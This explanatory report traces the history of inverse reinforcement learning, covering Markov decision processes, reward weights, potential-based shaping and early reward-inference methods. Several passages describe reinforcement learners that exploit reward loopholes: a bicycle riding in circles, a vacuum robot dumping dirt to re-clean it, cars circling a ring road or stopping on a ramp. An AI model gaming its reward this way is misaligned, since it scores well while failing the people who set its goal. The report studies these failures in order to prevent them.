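# Inverse reinforcement learning as a response to the failures of hand-written rewards

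## What is a hand-written reward, and in what ways can it fail?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the learner receives at each step, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. In most applications a person writes this rule directly, choosing its terms and their relative sizes, which makes it a hand-written reward. Between 2000 and 2004 a few papers proposed having the machine infer the reward function from an expert's behaviour instead, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. Part of their case was that good rewards are hard to write by hand.

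### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines as a tuple (S, A, T, γ, D, R). One example is a car on a highway with two lanes in its direction. It has come up behind a truck travelling at half the speed limit, and faster traffic is passing on the left.

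- S is the set of states. A state here records the car's lane and speed, the distance and speed of the truck, and the same for the nearest car in the left lane.
- A is the set of actions, such as holding the lane, moving left, moving right or braking.
- T gives the transitions, that is, the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. If the car moves left, the driver behind may brake or may not.
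- D is the probability distribution from which the starting state comes.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.
- R is the reward function, which gives a number to each state.

States are "Markov" if, as Barto puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the present state provides the same information about what happens next as the whole history would. The truck's speed has to be part of the state because distance alone does not show whether the gap is closing.

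A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. "Stay behind the truck" is a policy, and so is "pull out whenever the left lane has a ten-metre space". The value of a policy π is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The learner looks for the policy with the highest value. Its only information about what the designer wants is R, so R has to reflect everything the designer cares about.

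### What the designer has to decide

Designers commonly build R from features, which are measured properties of a state. Abbeel and Ng write it as a weighted sum:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature measurements, each between 0 and 1, and w is the list of weights, which set how much each feature counts. A negative weight makes a feature something to avoid.

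Choosing the features is already a large task. For highway driving, Abbeel and Ng mention following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds fuel, wear on the vehicle, obedience to the law, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Passengers, people outside the car, the manufacturer and the regulator would not all agree on the list or its priorities. Features can also overlap. A designer who penalizes both collisions and repair costs penalizes a dent in the car's own bumper twice, perhaps without noticing.

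The designer must then choose how to measure each feature. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might give a reward of +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic near the junction, and −1 for one that does the opposite. This reward accounts for the need to match the traffic's speed but not the need to keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, so the designer has to tune it further.

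The last part of the reward to consider is the weights. Suppose the designer of the highway car uses only two features: speed, as a fraction of the limit, and "short gap", which is 1 when another vehicle is dangerously near and 0 otherwise. Staying behind the truck gives a speed of 0.5 at every step. Overtaking gives full speed at every step but includes one step with a short gap while the car squeezes in. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that overtaking always succeeds and the road never ends, and count from the step after the decision with γ = 0.9. A value of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

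| Policy | Total speed | Total short gap | Value with weights 1 and −3 | Value with weights 1 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Overtake | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The best policy is to overtake when the weight on short gaps is −3 and to wait when it is −6, with the switch at −5. The two middle columns show what Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average. A policy's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. Doubling both weights would double every value and change no decision, so the designer is really choosing how much extra speed justifies one step of danger. Few drivers could say how they make that trade-off themselves. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction for general readers, asks them to imagine specifying exactly how much more pedestrians matter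 than stop signs.

### Trade-off errors, missing features and loopholes

A trade-off error is a reward with the right features but the wrong weights. Suppose the designer of the highway car saw this gap and would much rather the car waited. If the written weight is −3, the car pulls out anyway. The reward includes both concerns, and the learner has balanced them according to the weights it was given.

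Errors of this sort appear in published work. Knox and colleagues compared the scores for a drive that ends in a collision halfway to the destination and for a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten papers on learned driving that they examined most closely. In seven of the nine, the crash scored higher than staying parked. A collision penalty that is too small relative to the reward for progress is enough to produce this result.

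Other failures come from something the designer left out. The two-feature reward does not measure how hard the car brakes, so a policy that throws passengers against their seat belts scores as well as a smooth one if their speeds and gaps are the same. Knox and colleagues give a similar example, in which a reward for progress that ignores passenger experience may produce harsh acceleration and jerk. A missing feature is mathematically the same as a feature with weight zero, but it needs a different remedy from a trade-off error. Adjusting the weights on speed and gap will not make the ride comfortable, so someone has to notice that comfort matters and find a way to measure it.

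An omission can be difficult to notice when it does no harm during testing. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a designer who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't properly account for, and drives through it. On any map without lava, her reward produces the same behaviour as one that penalises lava, so her tests could not have revealed the omission.

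The remaining failure is the reward loophole, a way to score highly on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. It typically arises when a feature only stands in for the goal. For example, suppose the highway car is on a ring road, with its destination at one of the exits, and the designer rewards speed because fast cars usually arrive sooner. If the drive and its rewards end on arrival, taking the exit earns nothing more, while circling at full speed earns 10, so a car that maximizes the reward never arrives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a general form of this mistake, in which the written reward gives some credit for being well placed to reach the goal as well as for the goal itself. It presents a simple example where even a slight mixture of the two leads to severe misalignment.

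Knox and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a drawing of an agent that moves in circles to collect reward for progress. This type of failure was already known, and a simulated bicycle had done much the same in the 1990s. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the 19 driving publications they reviewed. They suggest this may be because the designers had tuned their rewards by trial and error and would have caught one.

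*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a loophole in a traffic simulation where learned policies controlled some of the cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. The true aim included short commutes, but the written reward used average velocity instead. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average velocity, but it also lengthened the average commute because the people in the stopped car were not moving.

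The ring-road reward is also missing a feature, arrival, but that label matters less than what the learner does. The car that brakes harshly still takes its passengers where they want to go, with discomfort as a side effect, while the circling car collects its reward instead of taking them there.

### Where the failures overlap

Suppose the designer of the ring-road car sees it circling and adds a feature that is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 5. At the exit, leaving now yields 5 and circling forever yields 10, so the car keeps circling. The reward now includes the goal and the features are adequate, so by definition this is a trade-off error. It is also a loophole, because the wrong weight makes circling more rewarding than leaving. Any arrival weight above 10 would close it.

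Even that repair depends on the discount factor γ, which seems to have little to do with driving. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, circling is worth 100, and an arrival weight of 20, which was large enough before, no longer prevents it. With no discounting and no time limit, no finite weight would be large enough.

Pan and colleagues' results show that a wrong weight does not always do this much damage. They sorted nine faulty rewards by how each differed from the true one. Four had the right concerns in the wrong proportions, and in their summary only one of these, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly, caused the true reward to drop. The drop came suddenly as the networks grew. The paper doesn't describe how those cars drove, so it is unclear whether they had found an exploit or were just changing lanes too much. Another four rewards used different quantities to measure the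 intended aim or left one out, and three of these led to a drop. The remaining reward measured the right quantity over too small an area, and it also led to a drop. Because the researchers built all nine cases themselves, the results cannot establish how often each kind of failure occurs in practice, but they do establish that a designer can get a weight wrong without causing the true reward to drop.

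Formal definitions tend not to separate these kinds of failure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a written reward and a true reward as a "hackable" pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. The impatient overtaker, the harsh braker and the circling car can all meet that condition. The definition is useful for deciding when a written reward is safe to optimise, but it is too broad to show which failures a given remedy would fix. Better weights would help the overtaker, could not help the braker, and would help the circling car only once arrival was among the reward's features.

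### Learning the reward from an expert

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), define inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the highway example, the machine would watch a good driver behind many trucks, see which gaps she accepts or refuses, and look for reward weights under which her choices make sense. The answer is rarely unique. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good.

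Apprenticeship learning aims to perform a task about as well as an expert. Abbeel and Ng use the term for any learning from an expert's demonstrations, but their own method works by inferring a reward. From here on, this report uses the term only for methods that infer a reward.

The more direct alternative is to copy the expert's actions, which is called behaviour cloning. It uses the demonstrations as examples to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state. Its main weakness, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that small errors carry the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples and so makes larger errors. The book gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at one the expert never passed. A robot that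 infers a reward could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference to streets absent from the demonstrations.

Linear inverse reinforcement learning, though, learns only the feature weights from the expert's behaviour. A person still chooses the features, and Abbeel and Ng assume they are known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about. The method therefore addresses trade-off errors most directly, and any claim that it also helps with missing features or loopholes needs separate evidence.

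Researchers can agree on the facts of such a failure and still disagree about what should follow from it. On one view, a loophole shows only that the designer wrote the wrong reward and needs to correct it. The ring-road car just maximised the reward it received, and Knox and colleagues complain that terms such as "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also trace the failure to the designer, but they argue that because designers are fallible, nobody should expect them to write the reward perfectly, and the machine needs a method that allows for their mistakes.

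## Who was blamed for reward loopholes before inverse reinforcement learning?

Before 2000, researchers who wrote about reward loopholes mostly blamed the person who had written the reward. The strong form of this position, later called the designer-error view, holds that a loophole shows only that the designer made a mistake. Textbook authors of the 1990s assumed something close to this view when they gave advice, more than they argued for it. Their wording was often more careful than the label suggests.

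### Advice to the designer

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), for many years the field's main textbook, gave what became the standard advice. They write that the agent always learns to maximise its reward, so people must choose rewards that lead the agent to achieve their goals in the process. The reward is a way of telling the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

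One of Sutton and Barto's examples is chess. The natural rewards are +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A designer who knows the game might want to add points for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre, since strong players try to do both. They advise against this because the program might find a way to take pieces even if that meant losing the game. They do not report a program that did so.

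The rule is harder to follow than it looks, and some of Sutton and Barto's own examples come close to breaking it. They suggest rewarding a robot that tidies an office for each soda can it collects "(and confirmed as empty)". The words in brackets close the loophole of taking full cans off people's desks, but the robot could still drop an empty can and pick it up again. For an arm that moves objects, they combine a reward for each object placed with a small penalty for jerky motion, although smoothness is arguably part of how the arm does its job. Sutton and Barto concede that the choice of states and actions is "at present more art than science", but their section on goals and rewards has no similar remark about the choice of rewards.

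They do rule out one way of cheating by placing the source of the reward outside the agent, which should not be able to "simply decree that the reward has been received". This prevents the agent from setting its own reward, but not from earning a high reward by doing the wrong thing.

The advice fits an assumption that researchers later named the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by a goal or purpose can be described as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If that is true, every task a person has in mind has a reward function that expresses it. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the wording to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017. In 1998, Sutton and Barto made the weaker claim that formulating goals this way might seem limiting but had proved flexible and widely applicable in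 practice.

Under the hypothesis, only the designer can be blamed when the learner behaves badly. If a correct reward for driving exists, and the learner maximises whatever reward it receives, then a car that circles forever does so because someone wrote a different reward. But the hypothesis is only that a correct reward exists. It includes no method for finding one, and even a very careful designer might fail to find it.

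Researchers have since questioned the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions and argues for moving away from them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. If a goal does not meet them, the designer could not have found a correct reward for it.

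### The vacuum cleaner that makes its own dirt

The best-known textbook loophole concerns a robot that vacuums a floor. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call the amount of dirt the robot cleans up in an eight-hour shift a "plausible" way for an outside observer to measure its success. In a footnote, they warn people who set such measures that "you often get what you ask for". A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score.

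People usually quote a later version. In the 2010 edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the example is in the main text, and the robot cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter also includes a general rule that it is better to design a performance measure "according to what one actually wants in the environment" than according to how one thinks the agent should behave. The 1995 chapter contains neither the dumping nor the rule. The second edition of the book appeared in 2003, after the first paper on inverse reinforcement learning, so only the footnote is evidence of what Russell and Norvig had published before that paper.

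The measure they recommend in the later version gives one point for each clean square at each time step. Suppose the floor has two squares with one unit of dirt on each, and at each of 1,000 steps the robot can suck up dirt, move, or dump what it has collected. If the score is the amount of dirt cleaned up, a robot that cleans both squares and stops scores 2, while one that stays on one square, alternately sucking up dirt and dumping it, scores 500. Under the recommended measure, the first robot scores 1,998 and the second scores 500.

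By Russell and Norvig's definition, the robot that carries in dirt is behaving rationally. A rational agent does whatever it expects will maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows, so if the result is absurd, the fault lies with the measure. But a designer might choose a bad measure for reasons other than carelessness. The 1995 footnote gives one such reason, which is that the cleanliness of the floor, the thing the designer cares about, is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. A designer could therefore see the weakness of measuring dirt and still do it because cleanliness is too hard to determine.

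Later readers have made the example more specific than it was. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes it as a seemingly reasonable but incorrect reward function, and uses it to introduce the problem of giving machines the right objectives. In 1995, Russell and Norvig were discussing a performance measure, which observers apply from outside, rather than a reward function. They pointed out that an agent can often perform well with no explicit knowledge of this measure. Their warning matters more in reinforcement learning, where the learner searches directly for behaviour that raises the score.

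### The bicycle that rode in circles

Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only the final result can leave a learner with nothing to learn from. Suppose a learner riding a simulated bicycle earns a reward only when it reaches a target a kilometre away. If it cannot yet balance, it will keep falling over long before it arrives, so it receives no reward and cannot tell which rides were more promising. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal. They give up some of the safety of rewarding only the final result because the learner might otherwise never achieve it.

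Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) faced this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. They took the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology and used separate neural networks for balancing and for steering towards the target.

In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They blamed the reward they had written. In an explanation quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a later shaping theorem, they said they had rewarded progress towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it", so the circling "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

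On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and 100 metres further away during the other. If the reward is proportional to the metres gained, and there is no penalty for moving away, each lap earns as much as 100 metres of real progress. Ten laps earn as much as the whole 1,000-metre trip to the goal. The bicycle can keep earning reward by circling, but it has no more progress to make once it reaches the goal.

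The loophole can be closed by making the penalty for moving away equal to the reward for moving closer, so that a full lap adds up to zero, at least before discounting. The same fix would help with other rewards for an intermediate step that the agent can undo and repeat. For example, a soccer-playing robot that gets a bonus for each touch of the ball might collect more reward by tapping it continually than by scoring.

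It is hard to call Randløv and Alstrøm careless. A reward for moving towards the goal seems reasonable, and the danger is hard to see until one thinks of a path that returns to its starting point. They found the problem by running the experiment. Their case supports the designer-error view about where the fault lies, but it also suggests that designers need something better than general advice to avoid such mistakes.

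### When is an extra reward safe?

A year before Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. They were looking for a condition that a designer could check. According to their abstract, some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping arise from extra rewards that are not based on a potential.

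A potential, written Φ, is a function that gives a number to each state. The designer can choose any numbers, though they would normally be higher for states that seem closer to success. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares it to a topography, with each state at a certain height. The learner earns extra reward for going up and loses it for going down. For a move from state s to state s', the extra reward F is:

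F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor of the original task. The learner trains on R + F, where R is the original reward. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R.

The reason is that the extra rewards telescope, meaning that each one cancels part of the next when they are added up. Over three steps, starting from state s₀, the discounted total is:

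[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. As the number of steps grows, γ raised to that number shrinks towards zero, and if the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on where the learner starts. The extra reward therefore changes the value of every policy from that state by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

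A task with three states shows the effect. From state A the learner can only move to B. From B it can return to A or move to the goal, G, where the task ends. Reaching G earns 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under this original reward, going straight from A to G is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and moving back and forth between A and B is worth nothing.

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards G. Going to G earns 1 for the first step and 3 + 1 = 4 for the second, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A learner that loops earns the bonus on every other step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. Looping therefore earns more than going to G, as it did for the bicycle.

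With a potential of Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0, the step from A to B earns an extra 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. One round of the loop is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The final step from B to G also earns an extra −1, which reduces its reward to 3 − 1 = 2. Going from A to G through B is then worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7.

| Reward | Value of looping | Value of going to G |
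|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0 | 2.7 |
| With a bonus of 1 for each step towards G | 5.26 | 4.6 |
| With the same bonus and a penalty of 1 for each step away | 0.53 | 4.6 |
| With the potential | 0 | 2.7 |

The values in the last row match those in the first because the learner starts in A, where the potential is 0. If Φ(A) were 2, both values in the last row would be 2 lower, and going to G would still be better by 2.7.

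A nonzero potential at the goal G changes the total reward, because the task ends there and no later step cancels it. If a designer gave G the highest potential, say Φ(G) = 5, going to G would gain an extra 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 and looping would gain nothing extra. That does no harm here, but it could change the decision in a task where the best policy is to avoid or delay an ending. Setting the potential to zero wherever the task ends avoids the problem.

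### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary if the designer makes no further assumptions about the task. Any other change to the reward may then lead to suboptimal policies, except for the positive linear transformations familiar from utility theory, such as doubling every reward. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. The third row of the table shows the repair suggested by the bicycle example, which ranks the two policies correctly.

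However, its success depends on the original reward. Suppose that reaching G gives a reward of −1 instead of 3. Going to G is then worth −0.9 and looping is worth 0, so the learner should stay in the loop. With the bonus of 1 for a step towards G and the penalty of 1 for a step away, going to G is worth 1 and looping is worth 0.53, so the learner wrongly goes to G. With the potential, the values remain −0.9 and 0, so the learner stays in the loop.

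A designer who knows the task well enough can sometimes use a bonus that does not come from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. But designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they do not know how the task will play out. A potential lets them add guidance without that knowledge.

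The theorem also qualifies Sutton and Barto's advice. A chess designer can reward capturing pieces if she bases the potential on the balance of pieces on the board and sets it to zero when the game ends. The program then gains reward when it captures a piece and loses reward when it loses one, but its total for the game does not depend on how many pieces it took. This guides the program's play without changing what counts as success.

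Wiewiora's result explains why this works. Many learners store an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state, called a Q-value, and correct these estimates with experience. He compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections. They also choose actions with identical probabilities, as long as their choices depend on the differences between the estimates within a state, as they do in almost all common methods. The potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct a bad guess. A bonus like the bicycle's instead changes the learner's objective.

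A safe potential is not always useful. Ng and colleagues tested theirs on grids where the learner had to reach the opposite corner, with a penalty of 1 per step. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. One potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square ten steps from the goal had a potential of −12.5. In another version, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential increased with each flag. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports substantial reductions in learning time.

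The gains may be smaller in harder tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), potentials made a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster. Their main advantage over ordinary shaping was that they were easier to tune, because the results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards. Wiewiora also warns that a poor potential can slow learning badly. If it sets the starting estimates too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

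The 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues gave designers a mathematical test for one kind of loophole, which changed what it meant to blame them. A designer who rewards progress without penalizing backtracking has still written a faulty reward, but she no longer has to foresee every way a learner might exploit the bonus. She can check whether it has the right form.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem ensures that the added reward doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, R, but it assumes that R is right. If R is wrong, adding a potential preserves the mistake. The ring-road car is rewarded only for speed, so no potential that is zero at the exit can make leaving the better policy. The shaped reward might even help the car learn to circle sooner.

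The same limit applies to trade-off errors and missing features. A potential does not correct the highway car's weight on short gaps or add passenger comfort to an R that leaves it out.

A designer also cannot replace the original reward with the potential alone. Consider a vacuum robot whose only reward comes from a potential equal to minus the amount of dirt on the floor. Dumping dirt and cleaning it up again no longer earns anything overall, which closes the textbook loophole. But suppose there is one unit of dirt and γ is 0.9. A robot that cleans it up immediately earns 0 − (−1) = 1 and then nothing more. A robot that never moves earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 at every step, and its discounted total is also 1. Because the totals are equal, the learner has no incentive to clean the floor until the designer supplies a separate reward that makes a clean floor worth more than a dirty one.

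## What reasons did the first papers give for learning the reward?

A designer who uses a potential still has to supply the original reward. Stuart Russell, one of the three researchers behind the shaping theorem, had suggested a year earlier that a machine could work out a reward from behaviour. He was first concerned with animals and people, whose rewards nobody wrote. Over the next few years, papers put more emphasis on engineers' difficulty in writing rewards, and by 2004 it was the first reason they gave.

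### Explaining animals and people

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to model how animals and people learn. Such a model needs a reward function, but scientists cannot observe an animal's reward function directly. To test the model on a real animal, they have to infer from its behaviour what it is maximising, if anything. Later accounts of the abstract list two further motives: teaching an apprentice by demonstration, and finding out how someone weighs several aims against each other.

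Arora and Doshi also credit Russell with the argument that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does, because even a slight change in the environment can make the old policy a bad one. In the example of the car behind the truck, a driver with a weight of 1 on speed and −3 on short gaps overtakes because that is worth 7 to her and waiting is worth 5. If rain slows the manoeuvre so that the short gap lasts two steps instead of one, the gap's discounted total rises from 1 to 1.9. Overtaking is then worth only 10 − 3 × 1.9 = 4.3, so she would wait. A machine that had copied her dry-weather policy would still pull out, while one that had inferred her weights and took the rain into account would wait.

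Economists had long used the same idea. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a branch of econometrics, with roots in the 1970s and 1980s, that estimates people's preferences from the choices they make over time. One of its examples is Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had varied so little that past data could not show what would happen if the government lowered it. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax, then calculated how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Preferences were useful to them for the reason Russell gave, that preferences should stay the same when circumstances change.

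### Ng and Russell's two motives

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Russell wrote with Andrew Ng in 2000, gives two motives for learning the reward. One sentence in the abstract mentions first apprenticeship learning, as a way to acquire skilled behaviour, and then finding the reward that a natural system is optimising. The introduction reverses the order, starting with animal and human learning and then turning to building agents.

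In the argument about animals, a foraging bee may weigh nectar against flight distance, time, and the danger from wind and predators, and a biologist cannot say in advance how much each of these counts. A designer who has only a rough idea of the reward that would produce good behaviour has a similar problem, except that she has to choose the weights rather than discover them. Ng and Russell suggest that she observe an expert and use the expert's reward. Their abstract does not mention that rewards are hard to write, although this is part of their case.

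### When does a reward explain a policy?

Before a machine can choose a reward that explains an expert's behaviour, it needs to know which rewards would do so. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy, π. Write R for the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the table whose row for each state gives the probability of every next state under the expert's policy. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads, so the list of values V satisfies V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives:

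V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. Now let P_a be the same kind of table for taking some other action, a. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the next step from Bellman's principle that a policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would improve on it. The current state pays the same reward whatever the expert does, so only the next states matter. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when P_πV is at least as large as P_aV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

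(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

This amounts to one inequality for each state and each alternative action. Any reward that is the same in all states, such as the all-zero reward, satisfies all of them.

Suppose a driver on an empty two-lane road can choose at each step which lane to be in next. She always moves to the right lane and stays there. Let r be the reward for a step in the right lane and l the reward for a step in the left. With γ = 0.9, being in the right lane is worth 10r. Being in the left lane is worth l + 9r, because she spends one step there before moving over. Her policy is optimal if 10r ≥ l + 9r, which simplifies to r ≥ l. The observer has learned only that she likes the right lane at least as much as the left. Rewards of 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left fit her behaviour, but so do 1 and 0.99, or −5 and −6.

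### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Many rewards can fit the same observed policy, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. To choose among them, they prefer a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. For each state, they subtract the value of taking the next-best action from the value of taking the expert's action, then add up these differences. They keep the rewards within fixed limits because doubling every reward would otherwise double the differences. As The Gradient explains, they also subtract a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which favours simple rewards.

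In the two-lane example, the margin is r − l in each lane, for a total of 2(r − l). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the method assigns 1 to the right lane and −1 to the left. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of reward, it assigns zero to both lanes, the useless answer it was meant to avoid. A computer can find the best reward quickly by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

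The driver's behavior determines only part of this answer. The method would still return the two extreme values even if she hardly cared which lane she was in. Ng and Russell call their rules for choosing a reward "natural heuristics", which seems fair, since the rules use no further evidence about the expert.

More varied behaviour does provide such evidence. If the highway driver waits behind the truck, an observer can tell that one step of danger matters to her at least as much as five units of speed, but not how much more. Watching which of many different gaps she accepts would narrow the range. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites a proof by Amin and colleagues that a machine can identify a fully rational person's reward if it can design a series of tasks for her. It also cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that this is impossible if the observer can assume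 nothing about how rational she is.

How much degeneracy matters depends on why someone wants to learn the reward. A biologist wants the bee's actual reward, so a different reward that predicts the same flights is a wrong answer. An engineer may be content with any reward that makes the machine perform well. Abbeel and Ng took the engineer's position in 2004. They wrote that their method might never recover the expert's reward, and promised only that it would perform about as well as the expert.

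The first papers also came to assume less about the expert. Ng and Russell's 2000 abstract refers to "observed, optimal behavior", and two of the paper's three algorithms require the expert's entire policy. The third uses a limited set of observed trajectories, which they considered more realistic. Abbeel and Ng later assumed only that the expert was trying to optimise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

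### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers had studied a version of this problem in the 1960s. An engineer designing an autopilot chooses a performance index, which assigns a cost to straying off course and to working the controls, and then computes the control law, or policy, that minimizes the total cost. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started with a given control law and asked for all the performance indices under which it is optimal. He limited his analysis to linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs.

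In a one-variable example, a craft's distance from its course, x, grows at a rate equal to x if nobody steers, and the autopilot pushes back with a strength of k times x. Any k above 1 brings the craft back. If the cost at each moment is q times the squared distance plus the square of the push, the best choice is k = 1 + √(1 + q). An observer who sees k = 3 can conclude that q = 3, so the autopilot acts as if it gives squared distance three times as much weight as the squared push. An autopilot with k = 1.5 also brings the craft back, but it is not optimal for any q of zero or more.

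The answer is unique here because the example fixes the cost of effort at 1, which rules out setting every cost to zero. By Kalman's main theorem, a stable control law for any system in his class is optimal if and only if it passes a test at every frequency. The test is of how well feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components.

Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, report that Kalman thought the inverse problem had scientific value because it might reveal properties that all optimal control laws share. He acknowledged the objection that engineers' hand-chosen cost functions are arbitrary, but this does not seem to be why he studied the problem.

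Obermayer and Muckler, writing for NASA, took the objection more seriously. They described designers who used a program to compute optimal control laws, trying one performance index after another until the result looked good. They quoted two engineers, Reynolds and Rynaski, who had admitted in 1963 that their real criterion was the judgment they applied during this "cut-and-try" procedure. Obermayer and Muckler concluded that the theory required a mathematical definition of optimal performance, which engineers could give only imperfectly. They also doubted that a single number could capture the many sides of performance, even in quite simple systems.

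They proposed working backwards from the behaviour of human operators, assuming that a person at the controls is optimising something. Leonard (1960), one of the earlier studies they discuss, suggests why it might not be obvious what that is. It compared models of human operators with the settings that would minimise the average squared tracking error. The two gave similar scores except for aileron control in a simulated F-80 aircraft, where the person had controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch, a priority the written criterion did not reflect.

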